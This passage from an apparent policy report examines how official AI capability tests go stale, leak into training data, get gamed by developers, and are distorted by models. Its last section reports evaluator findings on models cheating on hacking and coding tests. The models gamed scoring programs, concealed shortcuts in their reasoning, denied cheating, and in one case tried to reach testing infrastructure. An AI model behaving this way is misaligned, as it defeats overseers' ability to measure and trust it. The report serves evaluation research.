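METR has since added harder tasks but still finds strong models difficult to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities that matter for automating AI research are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and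 METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Today's models score well below the maximum on such tasks, but some of the tasks need people to judge the answers. A regulator that followed METR in using them would give up part of the legal certainty of a fixed test, because a developer could no longer predict its score by running a program.

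### How quickly hacking ability doubles

UK AISI applies the time-horizon method to a suite of narrow hacking tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program. It usually reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, posted in May, recounts this change and reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did far better than either trend predicted. UK AISI could not tell whether these models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

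Other estimates are in the same range. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the company Lyptus Research, working with ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. UK AISI calculates that METR's results for software tasks imply a doubling time of about 4.2 months since late 2024. The agreement is only moderately reassuring because all three estimates use the same method and could share its faults.

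By May, the suite was almost too easy to measure frontier models. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and solved the sixth every time once UK AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, success rates on the suite were so high that UK AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

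A test suite can stop being useful between model launches. After its first round of tests, UK AISI received a later version of Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before. An authority that tested only the first version would have missed this result.

The doubling times are more reliable than the horizons behind them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested. Still, an authority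 can plan its revisions around these trends with more confidence than it could set a legal threshold of eight hours.

A regulator cannot assume that the pace or horizons measured for software apply in other fields. In January METR noted that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for tasks that require operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. A regulator writing a test about biological weapons would need measurements from biology.

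### A rough formula for useful life

These doubling times give a simple estimate of how long a new suite will last:

useful life = doubling time × log₂(headroom) − drafting time

Headroom is the length of the hardest tasks in the suite divided by the length of task that the best model can do when drafting begins. If the best model can do one-hour tasks and the hardest tasks take 16 hours, the headroom is 16, or four doublings. If the length of task that models can do doubles every four months, they can do the hardest tasks after 16 months. An authority that takes 12 months to draft, consult on and approve the suite can then use it for 4 months, compared with about 14 months if it finishes in 60 days.

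The result is sensitive to the doubling time, as the table shows for the same 16-fold headroom.

| Doubling time | Useful life after 12 months' drafting | Useful life after 60 days' drafting |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (UK AISI's estimate in November 2025) | 20 months | 30 months |
| 4.7 months (UK AISI's estimate in February 2026) | about 7 months | about 17 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | about 14 months |

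If an authority had just begun a year-long drafting process when UK AISI made its first estimate, the expected life of its test suite would have fallen from 20 months to about 7 by the second estimate, three months later.

METR's suite allows a rough check of the formula. METR first published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, and the enlarged suite put it at 320 minutes. METR later set the limit of reliable measurement at 16 hours, three times as long. With the doubling time of 89 days that METR found for the period since 2024, the formula gives about 140 days for a threefold increase. METR posted its notice on 8 May, 140 days after it published the first estimate. The match is this close partly by luck, because models improve in jumps when developers release them. METR was also already calling the suite nearly saturated in its report for December to February.

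That early warning shows one weakness in the formula, which assumes that a suite stays fully informative until models reach its hardest tasks. Precision falls well before then, especially if there are few hard tasks. The formula also assumes that growth is steady and that the authority adds no harder tasks while it drafts. It doesn't account for developers training on the items or models cheating, either of which could end a suite's useful life much sooner.

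Another assumption is that each doubling of task length is an equal step in difficulty. Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 26 AI models and METR's 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with each doubling. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. If a regulator's hardest tasks take people half an hour, a single model release could use up most of the range the test seemed to have left.

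Building in headroom also takes a lot of work. If the authority takes 12 months to draft a suite and wants it to last another 12, and the length of task that models can do doubles every four months, the suite needs room for six doublings, or 64-fold headroom. If the best model can already do 16-hour tasks, the hardest tasks would have to take a person 1,024 hours, about six months of full-time work. Timing two people on each of 50 such tasks would take more than 100,000 hours. Cutting the drafting time from 12 months to 2 would extend the suite's useful life by ten months without making the tasks harder.

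### The procedure ages as well

A regulator with an endless supply of hard tasks would still have to keep revising how it runs them. In hacking tests, for example, results change with the number of tokens a model may use. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) found that about 8 per cent of the tasks in its narrow suite were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more.

Across UK AISI's hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs, or somewhat more slowly. A model uses millions of tokens on an hour-long task and billions on a week's work. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones that leave a suite room to measure stronger models. UK AISI estimates that "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20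 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

UK AISI has tested how the number of tokens a model needs grows with task length, but only for hacking and software tasks. The relationship fits a power law with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1, so tasks that are 16 times longer need about 7 to 16 times as many tokens. If an authority wrote a suite with 16-fold headroom but kept a token budget suited to its easiest tasks, models would run out of tokens before they had a fair chance at the hardest ones. The resulting failures would reflect the budget more than the models' abilities.

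Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased UK AISI's estimate of the best models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. It also made the trend for models released over the previous year about 60 per cent steeper, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. If growth were also 60 per cent faster than the 4.7-month doubling time implies, the true doubling time would be about 2.9 months. This conversion is rough because the two estimates cover different periods. But at that pace, a suite with 16-fold headroom would be saturated in just under 12 months, so one that took a year to draft would already be saturated when it took effect.

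UK AISI keeps the low limit for its trend estimates so that it can compare models over time and still calculate a horizon. In a July note on ways to measure ability, METR also notes that evaluators may hold spending down to keep models' scores distinguishable. This makes sense for comparing models, but it would undermine a rule-out test, because the authority would avoid saturation by measuring less ability than an attacker could get from the model. Falling prices make the problem worse, since a budget that only a government could afford this year may be within a criminal group's reach next year.

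Raising the token limit costs money. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a full evaluation as five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run, or as many as 27 billion tokens for one model. The paper also finds that 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens can distinguish one generation of models from the next. An authority could use short runs to choose which models to evaluate in full.

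A regulation could specify a stopping rule instead of a fixed number of tokens. UK AISI is working on such a rule, which it calls a minimum informative budget. Testers would raise the token budget until further increases no longer extend what the model can do. This rule would stay useful longer than a fixed number, but it would not always give testers a point at which to stop, because some scores never level off, according to METR's note.

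### When a saturated test still works

Saturation does the least harm to a trigger test, which has to be precise only near its threshold. Suppose the authority uses the 200 items from the earlier example and reviews any model whose ability exceeds their difficulty. For a model three units above that threshold, the standard error is as large as 0.33, but the model is still nine standard errors over the threshold, so it clearly needs review. The classified American hacking benchmark could therefore serve its purpose for some time after the best models had saturated it.

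Such a test ages differently, because more models need review as weaker ones cross the threshold too. If only the leading American models cross it today, and CAISI is right about the eight-month gap, the leading Chinese models would cross it within about eight months. The authority would then need more reviewers or a higher threshold. It could safely raise the threshold only if the capability had become less dangerous, perhaps because defences had improved.

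A rule-out test can also stay useful after saturation if its items are as hard as the dangerous task itself, because a model that solves them all has the dangerous capability. But the items often have to be easier than that for reasons of safety and cost, which makes a perfect score inconclusive. If 200 short intrusions stand in for an attack on a power grid, for example, a model that completes them all may still be unable to attack the grid.

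A model with a near-perfect score on a conformity test may still make errors that a stricter scoring rule would reveal. Suppose a model has a 97 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, and each try is independent. If the authority requires five correct answers in a row to each question, the model's expected score falls to 86 per cent.

The stricter score is closer to what matters for a model that gives medical advice to thousands of people a day. As METR points out, going from 95 to 100 per cent reliability can be far more valuable than going from 40 to 45. An authority could therefore keep a conformity test useful for longer by requiring consistent success on its existing items. This would not work for a rule-out test, because an attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds.

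Saturated benchmarks may also exaggerate what models can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how AI is used inside their companies. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because they rest on extrapolation, but METR agrees that its tasks are tidier than most real work. UK AISI's simulated company networks likewise have no defenders. An authority that took a saturated suite as proof of danger could restrict models that still fail against a defended network. It would have to test the models against a defended network to find out whether they fail.

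## What happens when developers know the test?

Developers who know a test in advance can raise a model's score without improving the model to the same degree. Test items can get into the training data, which researchers call contamination. Developers can also train a model on similar tasks, build many versions and submit the one that scores best, or submit repeatedly and use each score to guide the next attempt. A regulator can prevent direct copying by keeping its items secret, and it can limit submissions so that developers have fewer chances to pick the best version or learn from earlier scores. But it can do little to stop them from training on similar tasks, and secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the test.

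The general problem is Goodhart's law, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives in its popular form: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In the earlier example of a test with 1,000 fraud requests, the refusal rate is a good guide to how a model treats other fraud requests until a pass mark gives the developer a reason to train on the ones in the test. The score can become a worse guide even without cheating, for example when a developer tries ten training recipes and keeps the one that scores highest.

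### Test items in the training data

SWE-bench Verified shows how easily a public test leaks into training data. It asks models to repair 500 faults in open-source programs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked whether models had seen these problems in training. GPT-5, which had the official solutions, questioned three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for 15 turns per problem. Other models judged how much each answer revealed and checked that GPT-5 had not given the solution away. Each of the three models could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do this for one task when given only its identification number.

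OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. It found that the models had seen some of the problems, but did not establish how much this raised their scores. *BenchChecker* (2026) estimated the effect by removing the problems it classed as contaminated. The success rates of the ten leading entries fell by up to 11.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and by up to 55.9 per cent on the related Multi-SWE-bench. On SWE-bench Verified, the fall exceeded 20 per cent for problems that take a person one to four hours, but stayed below 10 per cent for shorter ones. Some of the removed problems may have been easier than the rest, which would also lower success rates. If the pattern is real, though, contamination distorts scores most on hard problems, which a test suite needs if it is to last.

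Comparing old items with freshly written ones is a more direct way to measure the effect. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) analysed results on three versions of four well-known benchmarks: the original questions, paraphrases, and new, unpublished questions of the same kind. They first checked their method on 74 models that other researchers had deliberately trained on one benchmark. Models trained on the original test questions gained about 19 percentage points on those questions relative to the paraphrases, after an adjustment for paraphrases that were harder for every model. Models trained only on the official practice questions showed no such gain.

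Xiao and Cheng then ranked 47 publicly released models. The ranking on the original questions correlated at 0.997 with the ranking on the paraphrases and at 0.972 with the ranking on the new questions, so contamination had barely changed the order. The models were older, from families such as Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, so the result may not hold for current ones.

Even if it does hold, it would reassure someone comparing models more than it would reassure a regulator. When every developer's training data contains the same test items, all the scores rise together and the rankings stay roughly right. But a pass mark is fixed. If contamination adds six points to every score, a model that would get 85 per cent on new questions gets 91 and passes a test with a 90 per cent pass mark, and so do its competitors.

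In a rule-out test, contamination hurts the developer by making the model look more dangerous. A developer that wants a low score could instead remove from the training data only the material that the known test items cover, and researchers looking for suspiciously high scores would miss this.

Contamination does not spoil every public test. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark with 615 public and 205 private items, reports that no model had the systematic advantage on public items that contamination would produce. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared coding agents' successful solutions with the official ones and found too little overlap to suggest word-for-word memorisation. Epoch AI, a research group, reran the science benchmark GPQA and found that leading developers had reported their scores accurately. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported 85.7 per cent and Epoch AI measured 84.5. This is evidence against exaggerated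 reporting but little evidence about contamination, because a model that has memorised public questions will do well whoever runs the test.

Test material can also leak in ways that a search for copied questions would miss. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) describe a private genetics test based on published case reports. A model that has never seen the questions may still have read the reports. A question that asks for a prediction becomes a memory test if the model's training data includes the outcome. A new word problem can follow such a familiar pattern that the model doesn't have to reason about it. Angulo and colleagues conclude that keeping questions private prevents only direct contamination. An official test of biology or hacking would be especially exposed to the indirect kind, since its writers would usually have to draw on published expert knowledge.

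### Practising the same kind of task

On Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, visitors put their own questions to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, so there is no fixed list of questions to leak. But developers whose models take part can collect the questions. To test how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same total amount of data, with 0, 30 or 70 per cent of it from the Arena. The win rate on ArenaHard, a test set whose results closely track the Arena's, rose from 23.5 per cent with no Arena data to 49.9 per cent with the largest share. The Arena data helped little on other tasks, so the model had mostly become better at the Arena. Several members of the team work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this, and the experiment does not depend on their view of the organisers.

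AI agents that write software can also score higher on test cases they can see than on hidden ones. *CAE-Bench* (2026) asks agents to build engineering simulation programs. Programs by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52.21 on the visible cases and 42.00 on the hidden ones. On the 22 tasks where its programs scored full marks on every visible case, they averaged 66.97 on the hidden ones. The hidden cases also covered different physical conditions, and *CAE-Bench* cautions that secrecy alone may not explain the difference.

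Public and private benchmarks can give quite different results for the same models. *How far behind are open models* compares models that anybody can download with the best closed ones. The downloadable models trail by about 8 to 10 months on eight private benchmarks, but by only 4 to 6 on nine public ones. The paper suggests that developers of downloadable models may filter out test data less carefully, or train more with the tests in mind. The difference could also arise because the two sets of benchmarks measure different abilities, or because testers who want to protect private questions often run downloadable models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly.

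CAISI found a similar discrepancy for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was about two months behind the leading American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report and eight months behind on CAISI's own suite. In software engineering, GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 1.5 times DeepSeek's on the public SWE-bench Verified and about 4.5 times on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. PortBench is a different kind of task, so practice on the public test may account for only part of the difference. DeepSeek could also have picked the benchmarks on which its model looked best. With an official test, the developer at least can't choose the benchmarks, and CAISI committed to its suite before seeing any results.

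### Submitting the best of many versions

Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4 in 2025. To measure the advantage, the team entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four models from other developers ranked between them. The difference was due to chance, but a company that could hide the lower score would have gained four places. Two versions that did differ scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

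A developer can also beat a pass mark by testing many versions of a model and selecting one that passes. Suppose a model must answer 450 of 500 items (90 per cent) acceptably, and its true rate is 88 per cent, so it ought to fail. If its answers are independent, it has about a 9 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the developer tests 27 equally good versions, each on a fresh draw of 500 items, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.093)²⁷, or about 93 per cent.

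If the 500 items are the same each time, the developer gains less from extra tries. Versions from different training runs make somewhat different mistakes, but they share many weaknesses, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. If the correlation between any two versions' scores is 0.5, the chance that at least one of the 27 passes is about 54 per cent.

If the developer's chosen version passed by luck, it will pass again whenever the authority repeats the same items, so repeating them cannot expose the mistake. On 500 new items, it would again have only about a 9 per cent chance of passing. The authority could therefore undo most of the effect by retesting the developer's final choice on items that weren't used to choose it.

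Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every result and limit private testing to, for example, three versions at a time. An authority could apply both rules to a secret test that only it can run. But if the authority has published the test items, a developer can privately test any number of versions on them, and the authority sees only the best-scoring one.

### Why feedback uses up a hidden test

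A test can lose its value even if nobody outside the authority sees the questions. Suppose an authority keeps 500 yes-or-no questions secret and tells developers only their total scores. A developer that knows nothing about the subject submits 500 sets of random answers. By luck, about half of these sets score above 50 per cent, and each of those is slightly more likely than not to be right on any given question. For each question, the developer then takes the answer that most of those sets gave. The combined answers would score about 71 per cent on the secret test but 50 per cent on any new one.

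Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe this attack and explain why it works so much better than picking a winner. (The best single set of the 500 would score only about 57 per cent.) Let n be the number of items and k the number of submissions. If the developer fixes all its submissions in advance, the largest error in any score grows roughly as

√(log k / n)

If it chooses each submission in the light of earlier scores, the error can grow as fast as

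√(k / n)

Under the standard bound, a single score on a 4,000-item test will be within 2.1 percentage points of the true value with 95 per cent confidence. If a thousand submissions are fixed in advance, all their scores will be within 3.6 points with the same confidence. But if developers adapt their submissions as cleverly as possible, the authority needs a thousand times as many items to keep the thousandth score as accurate as the first.

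Blum and Hardt ran the attack on a simulated competition with 12,000 answers, 4,000 of which determined the public score. They compared the usual way of reporting scores, used by the competition website Kaggle, with their own method. Under Kaggle's method, the reported score soon rose well above the true level of performance, while performance on the other 8,000 answers stayed close to 50 per cent.

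Their method, the Ladder, limits what the organiser reveals. The organiser announces a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by at least a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old best score. With a margin of one percentage point, a participant can receive a new score only about 100 times, however often it submits. The participant learns nothing from the small lucky gains that the attack collects. For k submissions and n test examples, the Ladder's error grows at most as the cube root of log(kn)/n, so even a very large number of submissions does limited harm. Another version sets the margin automatically, using a statistical test of whether the latest improvement is larger than chance would produce.

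The Ladder works less well if one participant can use many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A regulator has an advantage over a public website because it knows which companies it is dealing with. It would still have to count a developer and its subsidiaries and partners as one participant.

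For a licensing decision, an authority could reveal even less by announcing only "pass" or "fail" and stopping when a model passes. Every answer before the last is then "fail", so the developer could have planned the whole sequence of attempts in advance, and the smaller error, √(log k / n), applies. But an honest developer whose model fails gets no hint about what to repair.

These bounds describe a determined attacker, and ordinary competition can lead to much less fitting to the test. Blum and Hardt also examined a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams and found little sign that the teams had fitted their entries to the public score. A company whose launch depends on a result has a stronger motive to do so. An authority that expects to use the same items for years should limit feedback from the start, because it cannot take back what earlier scores revealed.

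### Keeping the items secret

In July, the US standards agency NIST began a programme of secret tests called the AI Technology Evaluation, or AITE (NIST, 2026). Organisations supply unpublished data, and developers volunteer their models. NIST runs the tests in an isolated environment so that developers cannot train on the data. The programme started with three tests and results from one example model, and NIST hopes to have hundreds eventually.

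| Test | Number of trials | How NIST scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny semiconductor devices that trap electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events in images | 3,000 | A cost for detection errors |

According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the agency will post the results of every submitted system along with the name of the organisation behind it. This should discourage developers from entering many versions and hiding the weak ones. NIST also intends to add harder tasks as models improve. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page adds that the agency will protect data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive material that is not secret. The page also warns against assuming that a model will perform similarly on new tasks. AITE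 has no pass mark, and none of its first three tests measures a dangerous capability, so it is more a trial of the procedures for secret testing than a test of safety.

Test questions are harder to keep secret when testing AI models than when testing people. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, point out that a tester who uses a model through the developer's online service sends the developer every question. The developer could store the questions and train on them, even by accident. An authority can avoid this by running the model on computers it controls, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public. The developer of a closed model would have to hand over the weights, which are its most valuable property, or promise not to keep the questions.

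If an authority publishes some test items and hides the rest, it can compare models' results on the two groups, but any differences can be hard to interpret. METR has published the instructions and solutions for 34 of the 228 tasks in its suite. Leaving those tasks out changes most models' 50 per cent time horizons by only 5 to 10 per cent, and some horizons rise. The exception is Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon falls by 40 per cent, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

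Almost all of that fall comes from a few AI research engineering tasks that ask the model to optimise something. Claude Opus 4.5 failed every attempt at one of them, while Opus 4.6 always succeeded. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on other optimisation tasks. METR therefore thinks the high scores are probably legitimate, and that the gap shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

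METR's explanation is plausible, but a model that had trained heavily on other optimisation problems would also do well on both sets, without ever seeing METR's tasks. The public and private groups are hard to compare partly because METR published all five of its research-engineering tasks, so the private group has none. An authority that wants to detect leaks by comparing results on public and private items should randomly assign items of each kind to the two groups.

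### What a secret test loses

Even careful test authors make mistakes. Three experts reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified before the benchmark's release in 2024. OpenAI later had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. These roughly 82 flawed problems make up 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. The most common flaw was a scoring program that rejected correct repairs because they differed in some detail from the original repair.

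OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Again, many of the scoring programs rejected correct work, though some accepted incomplete work.

Both audits relied on access to the tasks, the official solutions and the scoring programs. Only people with security clearance could audit the classified American hacking benchmark this way, so a scoring error could easily go unnoticed, especially one that rejects correct solutions. Such an error could keep a dangerous model below the threshold for review, and the model's developer may be happy to accept that result.

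Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, raises the related objection that outsiders will not know where the threshold lies, how officials chose it or whether they apply it consistently. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Hickok contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where regulators publish criteria and keep records that courts and independent experts can eventually examine.

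Officials have good reason to keep the hacking exercises themselves secret. As Hickok acknowledges, publishing them could show adversaries which attacks the government can and cannot detect. An agency can also check its own work thoroughly. In OpenAI's second audit, AI agents ran the scoring programs and studied failed attempts. They identified 200 of the broken tasks, with a researcher making the final decisions. The National Security Agency could do the same in secret, but it cannot reproduce scrutiny by independent outsiders who would be glad to prove it wrong.

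Truong and colleagues propose that the authority hide a test's questions, answers and scoring thresholds, but publish what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. They cite two precedents. NIST has kept the images in its face-recognition tests secret while publishing its procedures and detailed results. The organisation behind the SAT, the American college entrance exam, guards its questions but publishes studies of how well scores predict university grades.

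This is a better arrangement than hiding everything, and much of it would work even for a classified test. Without revealing any attacks, an agency could publish the number of exercises, the computing budget, the error rate its own auditors found and how often they check. Hiding the threshold is harder to justify when a licence depends on it, because that removes the legal certainty of a fixed test. Even with the design published, outsiders could not check everything, since many of the flaws in the SWE-bench problems were visible only in individual items.

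### When preparing for a test improves the model

Regulators want some kinds of preparation. If an official test includes fraud requests in 40 languages, developers may train their models to refuse fraud in all 40, which would make the models safer. Truong and colleagues review economic models of testing and similarly find that secrecy and randomness help when the people being tested respond by gaming the rules, while openness can help when they respond by improving.

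Preparing for a test produces real improvement when the easiest way to raise the score is to get better at what the test is meant to measure. This is more likely if the items cover the full range of situations that matter and developers cannot predict which ones will appear. A model can easily be trained to memorise 1,000 fixed requests, but if the authority draws 1,000 new ones each time, in different languages and about different kinds of fraud, it is probably easier to train the model to recognise fraud than to have it memorise every likely request. If the test covers only part of the problem, developers may improve only that part, as some carmakers did when they strengthened only the side of a car that a crash test would hit.

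An authority can check which of these has happened by testing the model on related problems that were never announced. If a developer has prepared for English requests about bank fraud, the authority can try insurance fraud in Portuguese. An improvement that carries over is probably real. In the Arena experiment by Singh and colleagues, the model failed this kind of check because it improved on ArenaHard but gained little elsewhere.

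The argument has less force for rule-out tests, where preparing means lowering a score. A developer could do that honestly by leaving dangerous virology papers out of the training data, so that the model never learns the material. A model that keeps the knowledge but has learned to answer badly might get the same low score. The authority could tell the two models apart by retraining a copy of each on a few harmless virology problems and testing it again. The model that had only learned to answer badly should improve much faster.

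## What happens when the model cheats or recognises the test?

A test result can be wrong even if the developer has done nothing wrong, because the model can distort it. A model can score above its ability by finding a shortcut to the answer, or below it by holding back. The evidence for cheating is strong. UK AISI detected attempts to cheat by every model it checked, and METR could not settle on a time horizon for one leading model because of such attempts. Models can also often tell tests from real use and may behave differently when they do, though the effect varies widely.

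### Cheating in hacking and coding tests

In July 2026 UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined five OpenAI and Anthropic models on hacking tests, without prompting them to cheat. UK AISI defines cheating as an action outside a task's scope, or against its rules, that reaches the goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. The label doesn't imply an intention to deceive.

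An AI monitor read the full record of each run, including the model's reasoning and actions. UK AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much cheating it missed by testing it on cases people had already found. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates.

| Model | Runs with a detected attempt |
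|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These figures count all attempts, successful or not, and are lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. UK AISI also manually checks the transcripts behind its published capability results. As far as it knows, undetected cheating has not inflated those results.

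UK AISI found no consistent link between how capable its five models were and how often they tried to cheat, and it thinks that training methods matter a great deal. CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* cites a different result from researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, who built impossible versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated on most of those tasks, and more capable models generally cheated more. The results may differ because cheating was the only way to score on the impossible tasks. Five models are also too few to rule out a modest trend. An authority would have to measure cheating in each new model.

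Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to detect cheating. The models in UK AISI's study did not consistently admit to it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much better evidence. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides for itself how much reasoning to write, wrote none in 87 per cent of cheating cases, according to The Decoder. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the cheating in 40 per cent of cases. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

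Cheating can also threaten the tester's own systems. UK AISI had accidentally made one task impossible, and the model tried to get into the testing infrastructure through an outside service, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but a model targeted a real software project in a separate UK AISI test that July (covered in a later section).

Successful cheating seems much rarer than attempts. Hamin and Edelman (CAISI, 2025) describe a search of the centre's old test records with an AI tool. They say a model cheats if it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task works in practice, even if no rule forbade it.

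| Benchmark | How models cheated | Runs solved by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking contests) | Finding published solutions online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looking up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Satisfying the scoring program without a real repair | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (known software weaknesses), CAISI's private version | Causing the required effect without using the intended weakness | 4.8% |

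These are also lower bounds, and they come from older models such as GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4. CAISI found that all 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench task, but no guess was right. The averages also hide differences between models. All five cases of gaming the SWE-bench scoring program came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which did so on about 1 per cent of its 498 tasks.

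Even a low rate of cheating can matter if the scoring rule gives a model several tries. Under the hypothetical authority's any-of-five rule, a model that honestly solves each exercise on 9 per cent of tries has an expected score of about 38 per cent, just below the 40 per cent threshold. If it also has an independent 4.8 per cent chance of cheating successfully on each try, its expected score rises to about 51 per cent.

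### Whether a cheating run counts as a failure

In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same testing software. The model's 50 per cent time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
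| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the lowest figure would put the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. If a law had set a threshold of 24 hours, the model would have been below it under the first rule and above it under the other two.

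In a test meant to rule out a capability, counting cheating as failure favours the developer, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of its long tasks, which matter most for a strong model. An authority could close the loophole and run the tasks again if it still had time and access to the model.

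In a hacking test, cheating may itself be evidence of a dangerous ability. Some models in CAISI's records crashed a server by overwhelming it instead of exploiting the intended weakness, which was the skill the task was meant to measure. An official specification would need to settle in advance whether such a crash counts.

METR dealt with the problem by using judgment. It used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend, to conclude that the model's software and research skills were not significantly beyond the state of the art. An official bound by a fixed scoring rule could not do that unless the law allowed other evidence.

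### Closing loopholes and reading transcripts

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends clearer rules, tighter test environments and transcript review. CAISI found that its own instructions were ambiguous. On Cybench, it had not told models that they couldn't look up solutions online. On CVE-Bench, it had forbidden them to look up additional information about a weakness, although it thought downloading the program's source code was reasonable. Its new rules allow the download and require the model to use the intended weakness.

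CAISI now runs coding tests offline, and in hacking tests it permits only software installation and certain approved websites. Scale AI found that performance fell by about 15 per cent when it blocked a site that hosts many benchmarks. But real attackers have internet access, so a rule-out test without it may understate what they could do with the model.

A regulator-written test has the advantage that an official procedure could set the same conditions for every evaluator. CAISI discovered that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, because the benchmark's documentation did not specify whether to allow it.

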